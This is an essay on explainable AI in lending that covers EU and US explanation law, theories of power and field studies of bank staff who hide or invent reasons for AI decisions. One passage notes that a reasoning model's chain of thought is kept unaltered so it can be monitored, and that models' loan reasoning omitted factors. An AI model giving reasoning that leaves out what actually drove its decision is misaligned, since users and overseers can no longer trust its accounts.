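In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas draw a more practical distinction between two reasons a model may be hard to make sense of. An inscrutable model has rules that are too complex for people to follow. A nonintuitive model relies on patterns that people can follow, but they cannot see why those patterns are relevant.

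Suppose a bank refuses every loan application submitted after midnight. The rule fits in one sentence, so it is not inscrutable, but hardly anyone would understand why the time should matter. Another bank might combine income, debts and payment history in thousands of ways. Customers would understand why each factor matters, but nobody could trace how the combination produced the result. A simpler model or an explanation tool would help with the second bank, but with the first it would only repeat the puzzling rule. The first bank's customers would need to know why late applicants default more often, if they do, and why the bank considers it fair to use that pattern. Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend that developers document the choices behind a model. They observe that most discussion "has seen the proper task as opening the black box", a passage quoted in *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman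 Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023).

However, people can't reliably tell by intuition which rules need defending. They may distrust a sound and harmless pattern because it is strange, or accept a prejudice because it is familiar. The rule about house moves, for example, is neither inscrutable nor very surprising, because many people would readily believe that frequent movers are unreliable.

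### Explaining without revealing the process

Some sociologists reject the idea that an explanation must reveal how a system works. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people construct their own understanding of what others say without ever seeing the thoughts behind it. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) concludes that an explanation is a further piece of communication that reformulates an earlier one to suit the recipient. It succeeds if the recipient "understands enough to respond, object, elaborate".

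Customers accept a loan officer's reasons without seeing inside the officer's brain, and Esposito considers it a double standard to demand more of a machine. On this view, banks need not choose between an accurate model and an explainable one, because a separate program can produce the explanation after the decision, however complex the model is.

Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, apply Luhmann's theory of communication to the design of explanation tools. In this theory, communication combines information, utterance and understanding. For an AI explanation, the information is what the tool selects about the model's operation, and the utterance is the form in which it presents this, such as a chart or a sentence. Understanding is what the recipient makes of both. An explanation's usefulness depends on the social system in which people receive it. A doctor reads a prediction in light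 of hospital protocols and must decide on treatment, whereas a court asks whether a decision was legal and a scientist asks whether a claim is true.

Keenan and Sokol want explanation to become a dialogue, and they complain that existing tools cannot revise their output in response to what people tell them. Language models can now hold such a dialogue, but it would not change a bank's decision to refuse an applicant unless the bank allowed the conversation to reopen that decision.

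Esposito argues that an explanation may, and usually will, contain different information from what the machine used, but that users should still be able to "explore, verify, contest" the result. These claims are in tension because users cannot verify an explanation that has no fixed relation to the decision. The comparison with the loan officer doesn't resolve this, since a court can question an officer who gives a false reason, and the bank can fire that officer.

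Esposito is right that people can contest a decision without seeing the model's internal workings, but they need some accurate information about what the decision depended on. The statement "With a 20-month term, the bank would have approved the loan" provides this without describing the model's layers or weights, and an auditor can check it by running the model again. Esposito also concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that anyone uses the system well. She treats responsible use as separate from explainability, while the critics consider it the main question.

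### What the methods assume

The people who invent explanation methods have their own ideas about what an explanation is. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, examined the original papers behind well-known methods to find out whether the inventors thought a true explanation exists and how far people can know it. Four of the methods are technically similar, since all pass information backwards through a neural network to show which parts of an input mattered, but Mattioli and colleagues assign each to a different school of thought.

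| Method | What it calculates | The assumption that Mattioli and colleagues find | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How fast the output changes as each input changes | An explanation exists, and the calculation reveals it | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | Which image regions matter most, using gradients and the network's internal activity | An explanation exists, and success at locating objects justifies the method | Contemporary realist |
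| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | A share of the output for each input, with the shares adding up to roughly the whole | An explanation is a human idealisation, supported by how the results look | Interpretive |
| Integrated gradients | Each input's contribution to the difference from a reference input | Nobody can explain a single input, only a comparison | Postmodern |

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that a field should choose methods whose assumptions match its own. Medical research, for example, assumes a reality outside the human mind, so they consider it incompatible with methods that treat explanations as existing only in the mind.

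A simple case casts doubt on the labels. Suppose a risk score is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. LRP and integrated gradients with a reference input of zero both give the first input a share of w₁x₁. An "interpretive" method and a "postmodern" one have produced the same explanation, so the difference lies in how their inventors defended them, not in the numbers. Mattioli and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that the boundaries are blurred and that later researchers may justify a method on other grounds. They move one method, DeepLIFT, from the postmodern group to the realist one when it forms part of SHAP, which bases the reference on the training data. A bank therefore could not tell from a method's name what it was assuming by using it.

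Comparing something with a reference point also probably does not imply a postmodern view of reality. Surveyors measure the height of mountains from sea level and still treat the mountains as real. Mattioli and colleagues class counterfactual explanations as realist, although these also compare the actual input with an alternative.

Their analysis is still useful as a warning to ask what a score is measured against. Suppose each month of a loan adds one point to the risk score. A 48-month term then contributes 30 points when compared with a reference applicant who asked for 18 months, but only 3 when compared with one who asked for 45. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the term look like the reason for the refusal and the second makes it look trivial. The analysis also shows that some inventors defended a method by how sensible its pictures looked, which tests whether the pictures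 match expectations, not whether they are accurate.

### What the law wants from reasons

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify several purposes for the legal duty to give reasons. Officials may take more care over a decision if they know they will have to defend it. Reasons help the person affected to challenge the decision, and they show respect for that person as someone who can think and answer. They also strengthen the decision maker's authority, because people more readily accept a decision that comes with reasons. The law has other ways to restrain judgment. *The Case Against Explainability* points out that jurors give no reasons but have to deliberate with each other.

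According to Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, AI explanations serve only the last of these purposes well, which is to increase trust in the decision maker, and they can do so whether or not that trust is deserved. A duty to explain cannot make a model more careful, because a model has no concern for how its reasons will look. They also doubt that text from a machine acknowledges anyone's humanity, or that it is what lawyers would call an explanation.

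*Lost in Translation* is probably too pessimistic about care. Having to explain a decision puts pressure on the people who choose a model's inputs, though not on the model itself. A bank that has to tell customers it counted the age of their cars may stop counting it. How far an explanation helps someone challenge a decision depends on what the law requires it to contain, and European judges have made that requirement more demanding since the paper appeared.

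### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, sets the basic rules. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Under guidelines from 2017, which Esposito quotes, this information need not be "a complex explanation of the algorithms used or the disclosure of the full algorithm".

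The Court of Justice of the European Union has since clarified much of the detail. Its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a German credit agency that calculated people's probability of repaying and sold the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, an applicant would have had the right to ask only the lender how the score was calculated, and the lender did not know.

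The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 2025 addressed what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, a counterfactual explanation, might be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

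Under the ruling, as in Esposito's account, an explanation need not disclose the whole process. But it must describe what was "actually applied", so a convincing story is not enough. In both cases, the standard became stricter because someone a company had turned down went to court, so companies and officials did not set it alone.

The GDPR standard has a large gap, because a bank can often avoid Article 22 by having an employee make a genuine decision with the model's help. The article may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to clarify that companies may automate a decision needed for a contract even when a human could make it.

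### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills the gap, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing loan applications (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

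The right is now in force, but its practical effect is uncertain. Under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the legislature postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will not apply to uses such as lending until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. An applicant could reply that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 too but did not.

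A bank may struggle to explain a model it bought, even if it wants to. The postponed rules include the supplier's duty to provide instructions that help users interpret the system's output. Technical standards will specify the details of many requirements for high-risk systems, and under the Act a system that meets the standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their deadlines. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. Much of what banks can tell their customers may therefore depend on standards committees, which few customers know about.

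Borrowers may get a more direct right from the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision.

### American credit notices

The United States has required lenders to explain refusals for much longer. Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later took them over. A lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. Telling applicants only that they failed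 to reach the required score does not satisfy it.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be accurate. They must relate to factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. It must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see what this has to do with repaying a loan. In Selbst and Barocas's terms, the rule addresses inscrutability but not nonintuitiveness.

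However, the commentary requires very little detail. It advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The kind of counterfactual the European Court suggested would be more useful to an applicant, because it could show how much longer would have been enough.

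The bank that counts house moves could comply with either standard. In the United States, it could give "length of residence" as its reason. In the EU, it could explain that it counts moves over the past three years and that the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer move. Neither reply would tell the applicant why the bank counts moves. The applicant could challenge the rule under discrimination law, for example by showing that the bank uses moves as a pretext for racial discrimination. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not prohibit discrimination against people for being poor, and a tenant whose landlord keeps ending the lease may have no other grounds for a claim.

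## How power enters an explanation: the argument step by step

The bank that counts house moves can choose among several accurate explanations. Critics regard this freedom to choose as a form of power. An invented example with simple arithmetic shows how it works.

### One score, many true answers

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of euros) + years in current job − 3 × missed payments

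and approves anyone who scores at least 10. One applicant earns €30,000, has spent four years in the same job and has missed one payment. The score is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7, so the bank refuses the loan.

The applicant is three points short. The bank would have approved them with €15,000 more income, three more years in the job, or a clean payment record. Many combinations would also have worked, such as €5,000 more income and two more years in the job. But the bank recently raised its threshold from 7 to 10 points, and it would have approved this applicant under the old threshold.

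| What the bank could truthfully tell the applicant | What the applicant might do next |
|---|---|
| "You needed to earn €15,000 more" | Look for a better-paid job |
| "You needed three more years in your job" | Stay put and wait |
| "You needed a record with no missed payments" | Check whether the record is correct |
| "You would have passed before we raised our threshold" | Ask why the bank raised it |

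Only the last answer is about something the bank did. Neither American credit rules nor the European Court's ruling clearly requires the bank to give that answer, because both focus on the applicant's data.

### Power-to and power-over

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes a long disagreement between theorists who define power as the ability to act, or power-to, and theorists who define it as getting other people to do what one wants, or power-over. An explanation can affect both. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, an applicant who learns of it can have it corrected and gains power-to. If the bank mentions years in the job and this leads the applicant to turn down a better post, the bank has exercised power-over.

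The best-known definition of power-over comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, an article from 1957. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A police officer who makes them turn when they meant to go straight ahead does have power over them. Dahl measured the amount of power as the difference between two probabilities:

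M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that people do something if the powerful party acts, and p₂ is the probability that they do it if the powerful party does not act.

Suppose half of all applicants like this one would stay in their jobs for three more years without any advice, and 80% would stay if the bank told them that doing so would get them approved. The bank's power over their choice, M, is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the bank mentioned income instead, some applicants would leave for better-paid work. If only 40% stayed, M would be 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which Dahl calls negative power. With the same money and the same model, the bank affects people's working lives differently depending on which true explanation it gives.

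Dahl's measure does not depend on intentions. By this measure, the bank has power over applicants even if its software picks the sentence at random and nobody at the bank cares where they work.

### Power and knowledge

Dahl's measure compares what people do with and without an exercise of power. It does not show how power affects what people know, which was Michel Foucault's subject. In a passage that the planning scholars Jensen and Richardson quote, Foucault wrote that "power and knowledge directly imply one another". In an interview, *Truth and Power*, he recalled that there had been no ready-made concepts for studying the "power-effects of psychiatry". Psychiatrists' authority over patients lets them make certain observations that then support that authority.

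Power can limit which true explanations are available before anyone chooses between them. For example, lenders record missed payments because they want to predict losses, but they have less reason to record that an employer paid the applicant's wages late. The bank can therefore easily cite a missed payment, but it may have no data on the late wages, even if they caused the missed payment.

### Forst's noumenal power

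Rainer Forst, a German philosopher in the tradition of Habermas, has a definition of power that fits explanations especially well. *Noumenal Power* (Forst, 2015) defines power as the capacity to motivate people to think or do something they would not otherwise have thought or done. This resembles Dahl's definition, but Forst adds that power works by changing the reasons people accept. He calls it "noumenal" because it operates in thought. A kidnapper's threat, for example, gives people a reason to pay a ransom. If they stop believing the threat, the kidnapper can still shoot someone but no longer has power over them.

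The reasons do not have to be good, and people may accept them without much reflection. For Forst, someone can exercise power through a sound argument, a threat or a lie, or by withholding important information to steer another person. Power is not bad in itself, since good teachers have it too.

An explanation can affect people only through what they come to think, so Forst's definition of power covers it. If the bank mentions only the applicant's record, it gives the applicant reasons to wait or change jobs but withholds a reason to question the threshold. Applicants are likely to accept the bank's reasons partly because they already regard banks as competent judges of risk. Forst calls this kind of standing "noumenal capital".

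Unlike Dahl, Forst thinks that intention matters. He originally applied the word "power" only to effects that the powerful party intends, and called side effects "influence". In a reply to his critics, *Noumenal power revisited* (2018), he also includes effects that the powerful party knowingly accepts. For example, a bank may install a standard tool for automated explanations without intending to keep anyone in their job. Once it learns that its letters have this effect and keeps sending them, it is exercising power in Forst's later sense.

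The political scientist Clarissa Rile Hayward, in *On structural power*, objects that social structures also bypass people's thinking, acting through incentives and bodily habits. Her main example comes from American mortgage lending. The Federal Housing Administration steered public investment towards exclusively white areas. White buyers who wanted a state-backed mortgage had to buy in those areas, whether or not they believed the racist story behind the policy. Forst answers that these buyers still accepted something, perhaps that nobody could change the system or that going along with it served their interests.

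That answer saves the theory by making it less informative. If responding to an incentive counts as accepting a justification, so does almost anything a thinking person does under pressure. Hayward's example also suggests a limit to what better explanations can achieve, since a buyer could have fully understood the policy, rejected its reasoning and still needed the mortgage.

A materialist objection goes further. In *Critical Apologetics*, an essay prompted by a 2023 statement on Israel and Gaza that Forst signed, Bou Ali (2025) argues that his theory detaches power from the organisation of capitalist society. She follows Marx in defining exploitation as workers producing more value than their labour power costs. On her reading, this is a theft of workers' time that the law does not recognise, and Forst misses it when he treats exploitation as a moral wrong against people's autonomy and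 dignity. Applied to the loan, her objection would be that the bank owns money the applicant needs, and would still own it even if every customer saw through its letters.

Forst replies to such objections that money moves only people who accept its use and have aims that require it. This is true, but someone who needs a loan to keep a home cannot easily give up that aim. Bou Ali's objection explains well why the bank is in a position to refuse people and write to them about it. Forst's theory better explains why one letter leads an applicant to complain and another leads the same applicant to wait three years.

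### The argument in five steps

With these definitions, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A decision has many true explanations.
2. The facts do not pick one of them.
3. Interests and norms do.
4. Whoever runs the system largely controls which interests and norms count.
5. So power shapes which explanations pass as reasonable.

The loan example is enough to establish that a decision can have many true explanations. The other steps need more support.

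### How far the facts narrow the choice

A defender of current methods could reply that faithfulness already resolves most of the problem. The bank can't tell the applicant "You are too young", because age is not in the formula. A stricter standard, like the American one, would also rule out misleading omissions. In this case, the bank could publish the formula and the threshold, which would leave it little to choose.

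The reply works for a model with three inputs. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan point out that a model may use a very large number of features, and that explaining them all would overwhelm people. Someone therefore has to select a few.

Developers often try to make the selection objective by looking for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. To do this, they need a way to compare euros with years. According to Barocas and colleagues, most researchers had settled on dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how widely a feature typically varies in the training data:

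distance = Σ |change in feature j| / MADⱼ.

Suppose two banks use the same scoring formula but have different customers. At the first bank, the MAD is €10,000 for income and one year for time in the job. An extra €15,000 is then a distance of 1.5 and three more years a distance of 3, so the bank's software recommends the smaller change, a higher income. At the second bank, the MADs are €5,000 and three years, so the distances are 3 and 1, and the software recommends staying in the job. The same applicant gets different advice because the two banks' other customers vary by different amounts. If more than half the customers have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero. The distance formula then divides by zero, and a programmer has to choose a substitute.

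American lenders face a similar choice. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two ways to find the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. Suppose the people who only just passed averaged 6.5 points for income, 5 for time in the job and −1.5 for missed payments. A refused applicant with 6, 4 and −3 is furthest behind on missed payments. If all applicants averaged 9, 4 and −3, the same applicant is behind only on income. Both methods are faithful to the formula, but they give different principal reasons.

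Requiring an explanation to be faithful also does not determine whether it should explain the applicant's score or the bank's threshold. The facts rule out many explanations, especially under a strict rule about omissions, but they leave more than one to choose from.

### What settles it instead

A safer version of the third step is that interests, norms, habits and defaults together shape the choice. Attributing it to interests and norms alone is too simple. Miller found that cognitive biases also play a part, and a programmer may use the MAD only because it was the software's default, a choice that need not reflect anyone's interests.

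The explainer's interests can still matter a great deal. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender usually decides on an interest rate as well as on approval, so it must choose which outcome to explain. Suppose an applicant needs 10 points for a loan at 12% interest and 14 points for one at 6%. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant how to reach 10 points without mentioning that 14 would halve the rate. An applicant who wanted only the cheaper loan might conclude that the lender did not offer one. Barocas and colleagues say the lender could base this choice on profit, on the customer's preference, or on its own opinion of what would suit the customer. They show that explainers have an opportunity for self-dealing, but only field studies and experiments can establish how often explainers take it.

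Norms can have a similar effect without any selfish motive. Bank staff may assume that a refusal letter should be about the customer, and so never consider mentioning the threshold.

### Who controls the choice

Barocas and colleagues argue that partial explanations give the decision maker a new form of power. A lender already had the power to refuse a loan. When it explains the refusal, it also decides which features to mention, how to compare them and what to assume about the applicant's life. Neither the law nor the technical proposals fully specify these choices.

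However, audiences and regulators can push back, as the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings showed. Protesters can also demand more than the law requires. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk gives the example of the algorithm the British government used to grade school-leavers whose exams were cancelled in the pandemic. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. According to Pamuk, the algorithm broke no legal rule on due process or discrimination. But after the government explained the choices behind it, people protested and two senior officials resigned.

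Refused borrowers would find this harder. The students received their grades together and could compare them, and the government had to answer to voters. Most of a bank's rejected applicants don't know each other. They can apply elsewhere or consult other sources, such as Credit Karma's credit score simulator, but a general simulator can't show them how a particular bank sets its threshold.

The bank may not have full control either, because it often depends on a supplier. If it uses a language model, the model's developer may decide how much of the written reasoning others can read. When OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, it showed users a summary and hid the full reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one reason, and also wanted to keep the reasoning unaltered so it could monitor the model. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May 2025, it began using a smaller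 model to condense long passages of reasoning, and it told customers who needed the full text to contact its sales team. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, let users read the full reasoning of the model it released that January.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* found omissions in open models' reasoning about loans. Such omissions are harder to check for when a tester sees only a summary, because the tester may not be able to tell whether the model's reasoning or the summary left out a factor. Full access to the reasoning would not prevent omissions in it, but one fewer party could filter the explanation.

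The fourth step therefore needs qualifying. Whoever runs the system shares control with whoever supplies it, and their control weakens when the people affected can compare their results, organise or sue.

### Accepted explanations and good ones

The conclusion that power shapes which explanations "pass as reasonable" can mean that power affects which explanations people accept, or that it affects which ones deserve acceptance. Forst makes the same distinction when he uses "justification" descriptively for whatever reasons people accept and normatively for reasons that are valid. The five steps support only the first, descriptive claim.

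The difference matters because an explanation can serve the explainer's interests and still be good. The bank may mention the missed payment because it wants customers who pay on time, but the missed payment may also be what the applicant most needs to know about. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. For example, OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety motive for hiding its model's reasoning, and the commercial motive does not refute the case for monitoring.

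Critics can accept all this and still think an explanation from an interested party should be checked. Pamuk argues that people who receive a single recommendation cannot tell whether whoever chose it took their interests into account. Even if the bank happened to choose the most helpful explanation, critics could object that the applicant has to rely on the bank's goodwill.

The argument may also undermine itself, as Habermas thought Horkheimer and Adorno's attack on reason did. Steven Lukes, a political theorist quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that power relations influence how people understand power. If he is right, a bank's lawyer could dismiss the critics' argument as a product of academic interests, just as the critics question the bank's letter.

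This is not a serious problem, because the conclusion is only that power shapes what people find reasonable, not that it determines all of it. Some of the argument is beyond anyone's influence. 6 + 4 − 3 is 7 no matter who pays the critic, and an applicant with 7 points would have passed under the old threshold. The claim that the bank ought to mention the old threshold is more open to influence, because it depends on a norm about what applicants deserve to know. Critics have to defend that norm with reasons that the bank and its customers can examine.

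Forst tests such reasons by asking whether people could share them as free and equal people, in an exchange undistorted by inequality. In a passage that Bou Ali quotes, he denies that there is any realm of reason beyond power but maintains that some justifications are better than others. Bou Ali doubts that he can hold both views, since she sees no standard left for judging between justifications if power has affected all of them. Forst's test is hard to apply, because nobody can observe a discussion free of inequality. But Bou Ali's doubt would apply equally to her own criticism of capitalism if people's circumstances fully determined what they could recognise as a good reason.

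### The price of recourse

Counterfactual explanations are meant to give people power-to more directly than any other kind. Their defenders think the benefit extends well beyond a single application. Pamuk reports an argument by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano that appeals to people's ability to make and carry out long-term plans. An unexplained refusal by an opaque system can upset someone's plans for years. An applicant who knows that three more years in a job will be enough for approval can plan around that date.

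Pamuk agrees that a correct counterfactual lets a person achieve more, but argues that it also gives the system more power over that person. The applicant learns what to do but not why it matters, so they can follow the advice or ignore it but cannot assess it. They can hardly ignore it if the goal is important enough.

In her main example, a child-protection agency adds counterfactual explanations to a tool that predicts which children are at risk. The agency might tell parents that they could keep their child if they attended appointments on time, gave up alcohol or moved house. Most parents would try to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. The agency would then have a say in where they lived and what they drank, and this would affect poor families most because child-protection agencies investigate them more often.

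In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of students whose posts matched. As another illustration, Pamuk imagines officials telling a student under this policy which phrases the student would have had to leave out to keep the visa. Other foreign students could use this information to protect themselves, but only by censoring what they wrote.

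The political theorist Arash Abizadeh uses the term "empowering subjection" for cases where people gain power-to by submitting to someone else, and argues that the gain can be real. Pamuk replies that "empowering subjection is still subjection".

Officials and loan officers gave people conditions to meet long before AI, so Pamuk needs to explain what is new. She argues that automation removes people's chance to plead their case in person, and that an algorithm's conditions are less likely to make sense. She adds that people who comply make the algorithm more accurate, which makes it harder to reform. The loss of personal contact results from how an organisation uses the system, since a bank could send a counterfactual and still offer a meeting. The claim about accuracy is doubtful as a general rule. If applicants stay in their jobs only to raise their scores, time in the job may become a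 worse predictor of repayment. Barocas and colleagues warn that if many borrowers respond to explanations, a lender may have to retrain its model.

They also raise the more basic problem that following a correct counterfactual may not work. Suppose the applicant hears that another €15,000 of income would have brought approval, and finds a new job that pays that much more. Income now contributes 9 points, but time in the job falls to zero, so the new score is 9 + 0 − 3 = 6. The applicant has done what the bank suggested and is further from a loan than before. Staying for two more years and getting a €5,000 raise would have produced enough points for approval, 7 + 6 − 3 = 10. The bank's statement was true only if everything else stayed the same, which rarely happens.

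Barocas and colleagues identify other assumptions that can fail. An applicant may have good reasons to change jobs, such as better health insurance, that the model does not cover. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so someone who waits too long loses the advantage. The bank may also change its model or threshold in the meantime, as the bank in the example already has.

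A lender could give better advice if it knew about each applicant's health, family and plans. But collecting that information would invade the privacy of the people it was supposed to help, a problem that Barocas and colleagues call the autonomy paradox. People give lawyers private information and follow their advice without feeling dominated, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interests.

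Defenders of recourse have answers to some of these problems. Sandra Wachter and others have proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed. Protecting the applicant from a new threshold in this way would reduce the applicant's uncertainty and limit the bank's power. Other researchers would give people several counterfactuals to choose from, or a tool for testing changes of their own, so that an applicant could find out that a new job would not help.

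Each further explanation reveals more of the model. If the applicant learns that either an extra €15,000 of income or three more years in the job would be just enough, and guesses that the score is a simple sum, they can work out that the bank values a year in the job at €5,000 of income. A few more answers would expose the rest of the formula. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist tools that threaten their trade secrets in this way. That resistance supports the critics' fourth step, because the company has the most to lose from a fuller explanation and also decides whether to offer it.

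The strength of Pamuk's criticism depends on what the counterfactual is compared with. Its defenders are right to value it over no explanation at all, because it gives the applicant something to act on without changing the bank's power to refuse. But a counterfactual alone steers the applicant towards changing themselves more than an explanation that also covered the bank's own choices would. Pamuk's case is also stronger against governments than against banks, since a borrower can try another lender but parents cannot choose another child-protection agency.

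### Transparency and its experts

Pamuk argues that disclosing as much as possible about the model gives the public too many technical details about inputs, parameters and calculations, without the background needed to interpret them. Explanation tools do not solve this problem, because many describe a simpler surrogate model, and someone has to decide which parts of the original the surrogate should represent closely.

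The public therefore depends on experts to interpret what the organisation discloses. Government officials often depend on them too, and may hire the company that built the system. These experts can decide what counts as bias, which findings to emphasise and how to simplify them. Pamuk concludes that transparency gives the most power to AI experts, many of whom work for companies that voters cannot hold to account.

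Pamuk's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of possible child neglect or abuse in a Pennsylvania county. The county published much of its data, explained its methods and invited outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and an evaluation that the county commissioned found no significant bias. But other researchers concluded that the tool's predictions did contain racial disparities, which staff had reduced by distrusting its recommendations. Pamuk objects that this remained a dispute among academics and that the families most affected never got a public defence of the choices behind the tool.

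The example also supports a more favorable view of transparency. Independent researchers could challenge the designers partly because the county had been open, and Pamuk accepts that disclosure helps people contest decisions when the alternative is total secrecy. Dependence on experts is also less worrying when the experts work for the people affected, as a borrower's lawyer does. The loan applicant could hire someone to examine the formula, but that person would find only that the bank approves loans at 10 points. To learn why it no longer approves them at 7, the applicant needs an answer from the people who raised the threshold. Pamuk proposes that those who run such systems should have to defend them in public.

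## Field studies and experiments on who shapes explanations

Barocas and colleagues showed that a lender can choose among true explanations to suit itself. It is harder to find out whether people who explain AI decisions really do this. The most detailed evidence comes from three workplaces.

### Experts who explain decisions they cannot change

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the human resources department of a consumer goods firm. In each, managers had introduced an AI tool to make decisions that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool but still had to explain its decisions to their clients.

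| | Bank | Plant company | Consumer goods firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool decided | Who gets a loan | Which seeds are good enough | Which candidates get an interview |
| Experts interviewed | 55 loan consultants | 15 seed sorters | 35 recruiters |
| Clients interviewed | 15 customers | 8 supply chain managers | 21 senior managers |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
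| Period | 2019–2025 | 2021–2023 | 2018–2022 |

The bank's consultants entered a customer's data into the tool and clicked "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons to help the consultant explain the refusal. Consultants often found these reasons baffling. One asked how a customer with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation".

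The consultants responded by hiding the tool's output and giving reasons based on their own expertise, which Mayer and colleagues call masking. They kept the screen turned away from the customer. If the page listed low income as the reason but the consultant thought the income was high, they might mention a new threshold or a bad credit history instead. One consultant found it convenient to blame inflation or the currency market, and added, "How should the customer know?"

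The consultants made up some of the reasons, which goes beyond choosing among true explanations. Invented reasons would not meet the European Court's standard. The consultants said they feared losing their jobs, because customers would apply online if they knew the software made the decision. "You don't want to admit that to the customer", one said.

The bank case is therefore direct evidence for the third step of the power argument, that interests help determine which explanation people get. It also complicates the fourth step, that whoever runs the system controls the choice, because the bank's management had provided the page of reasons and employees hid it to protect their own jobs. By 2025 a manager was worried that customers would stop seeing any value in personal advice.

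Mayer and colleagues say that masking eroded the consultants' authority because customers left unconvinced. Few customers objected openly. One said "I guess you know best", and another talked about trying a competitor. The evidence for this erosion is thin, since the researchers interviewed only 15 customers and do not report how many changed banks. Going to another bank also left the original refusal unchallenged.

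The seed sorters also began by masking. After decades of judging seeds by eye and hand, they had to explain the results of a machine that used X-rays and other imaging. They told supply chain managers that a batch had failed because of its colour or size, "even if that was not the reason from the model". The managers complained because they needed more detail to decide which country to send each batch to.

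The sorters then studied the machine's images and learned to connect details, such as uneven chlorophyll, with seeds that might sprout at different times. They met weekly with the managers and asked what each buyer needed. Mayer and colleagues call this "enhancing" because the sorters added their own new expertise to the tool's output. This strengthened the sorters' authority, and managers increasingly consulted them when in doubt.

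The managers also used the sorters' explanations against buyers. When buyers complained about seed, a manager could argue that they had looked after it badly, "so we don't refund them". The explanations gave managers more power-to, but may also have given them power over buyers, who did not attend the weekly meetings. The study does not establish whether those buyers were at fault, or test whether the sorters' explanations were faithful to the model. The sorters compared image features with how the seeds grew, which could show that a feature mattered to the plant but not that the model had used it.

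The recruiters had the opposite problem from the consultants, because their clients had never had much respect for their expertise. Senior managers believed their own business experience made them better judges of candidates. When a tool began scoring candidates' personalities in 2018, the recruiters welcomed it as a source of "data-driven facts". They practised showcasing, displaying the AI output prominently and leaving out their own judgment.

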